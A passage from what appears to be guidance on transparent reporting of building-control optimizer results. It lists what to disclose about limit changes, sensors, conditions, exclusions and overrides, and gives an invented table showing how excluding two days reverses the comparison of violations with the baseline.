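- **Changes.** The date, old value, new value and reason for every change to a limit or to the baseline rules.
- **The measurements.** How often each sensor took a reading, how much data is missing, and whether the results use averages.
- **The conditions.** The range of weather and load, any equipment faults, and how long each measurement was close to its limit.
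- **Excluded periods.** The reason for each exclusion, and the results with those periods included.
- **Changes of control.** The time and reason for every hand-back and override.
- **Violations.** The same figures for the optimizer and the baseline, separately for each limit.

For a single temperature limit in an office, the last item could look like this, again with invented numbers:

| | Optimizer | Baseline |
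|---|---|---|
| Occupied hours analyzed | 300 | 300 |
| Number of violations | 9 | 6 |
| Days with a violation | 5 of 30 | 5 of 30 |
| Time outside the limit | 12 h (4.0%) | 15 h (5.0%) |
| Largest violation | 1.1 K | 0.6 K |
| Longest violation | 3.5 h | 5 h |
| Size times duration | 4.8 K h | 4.5 K h |
| Time outside the limit, including excluded days | 22 of 320 h (6.9%) | 15 of 300 h (5.0%) |

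In this example, the optimizer spends less time outside the limit than the baseline when the two days are excluded, but more when they are included. Readers would therefore draw opposite conclusions from a paper that reported only the 4.0% and 5.0% and one that reported only the last row.

The best supplement to such a table is the sensor data. Twenty sensors recording every five minutes produce 518,400 readings in 90 days, which fit in a file of a few megabytes. With that file and the dated limits, readers could calculate any of these measures themselves.
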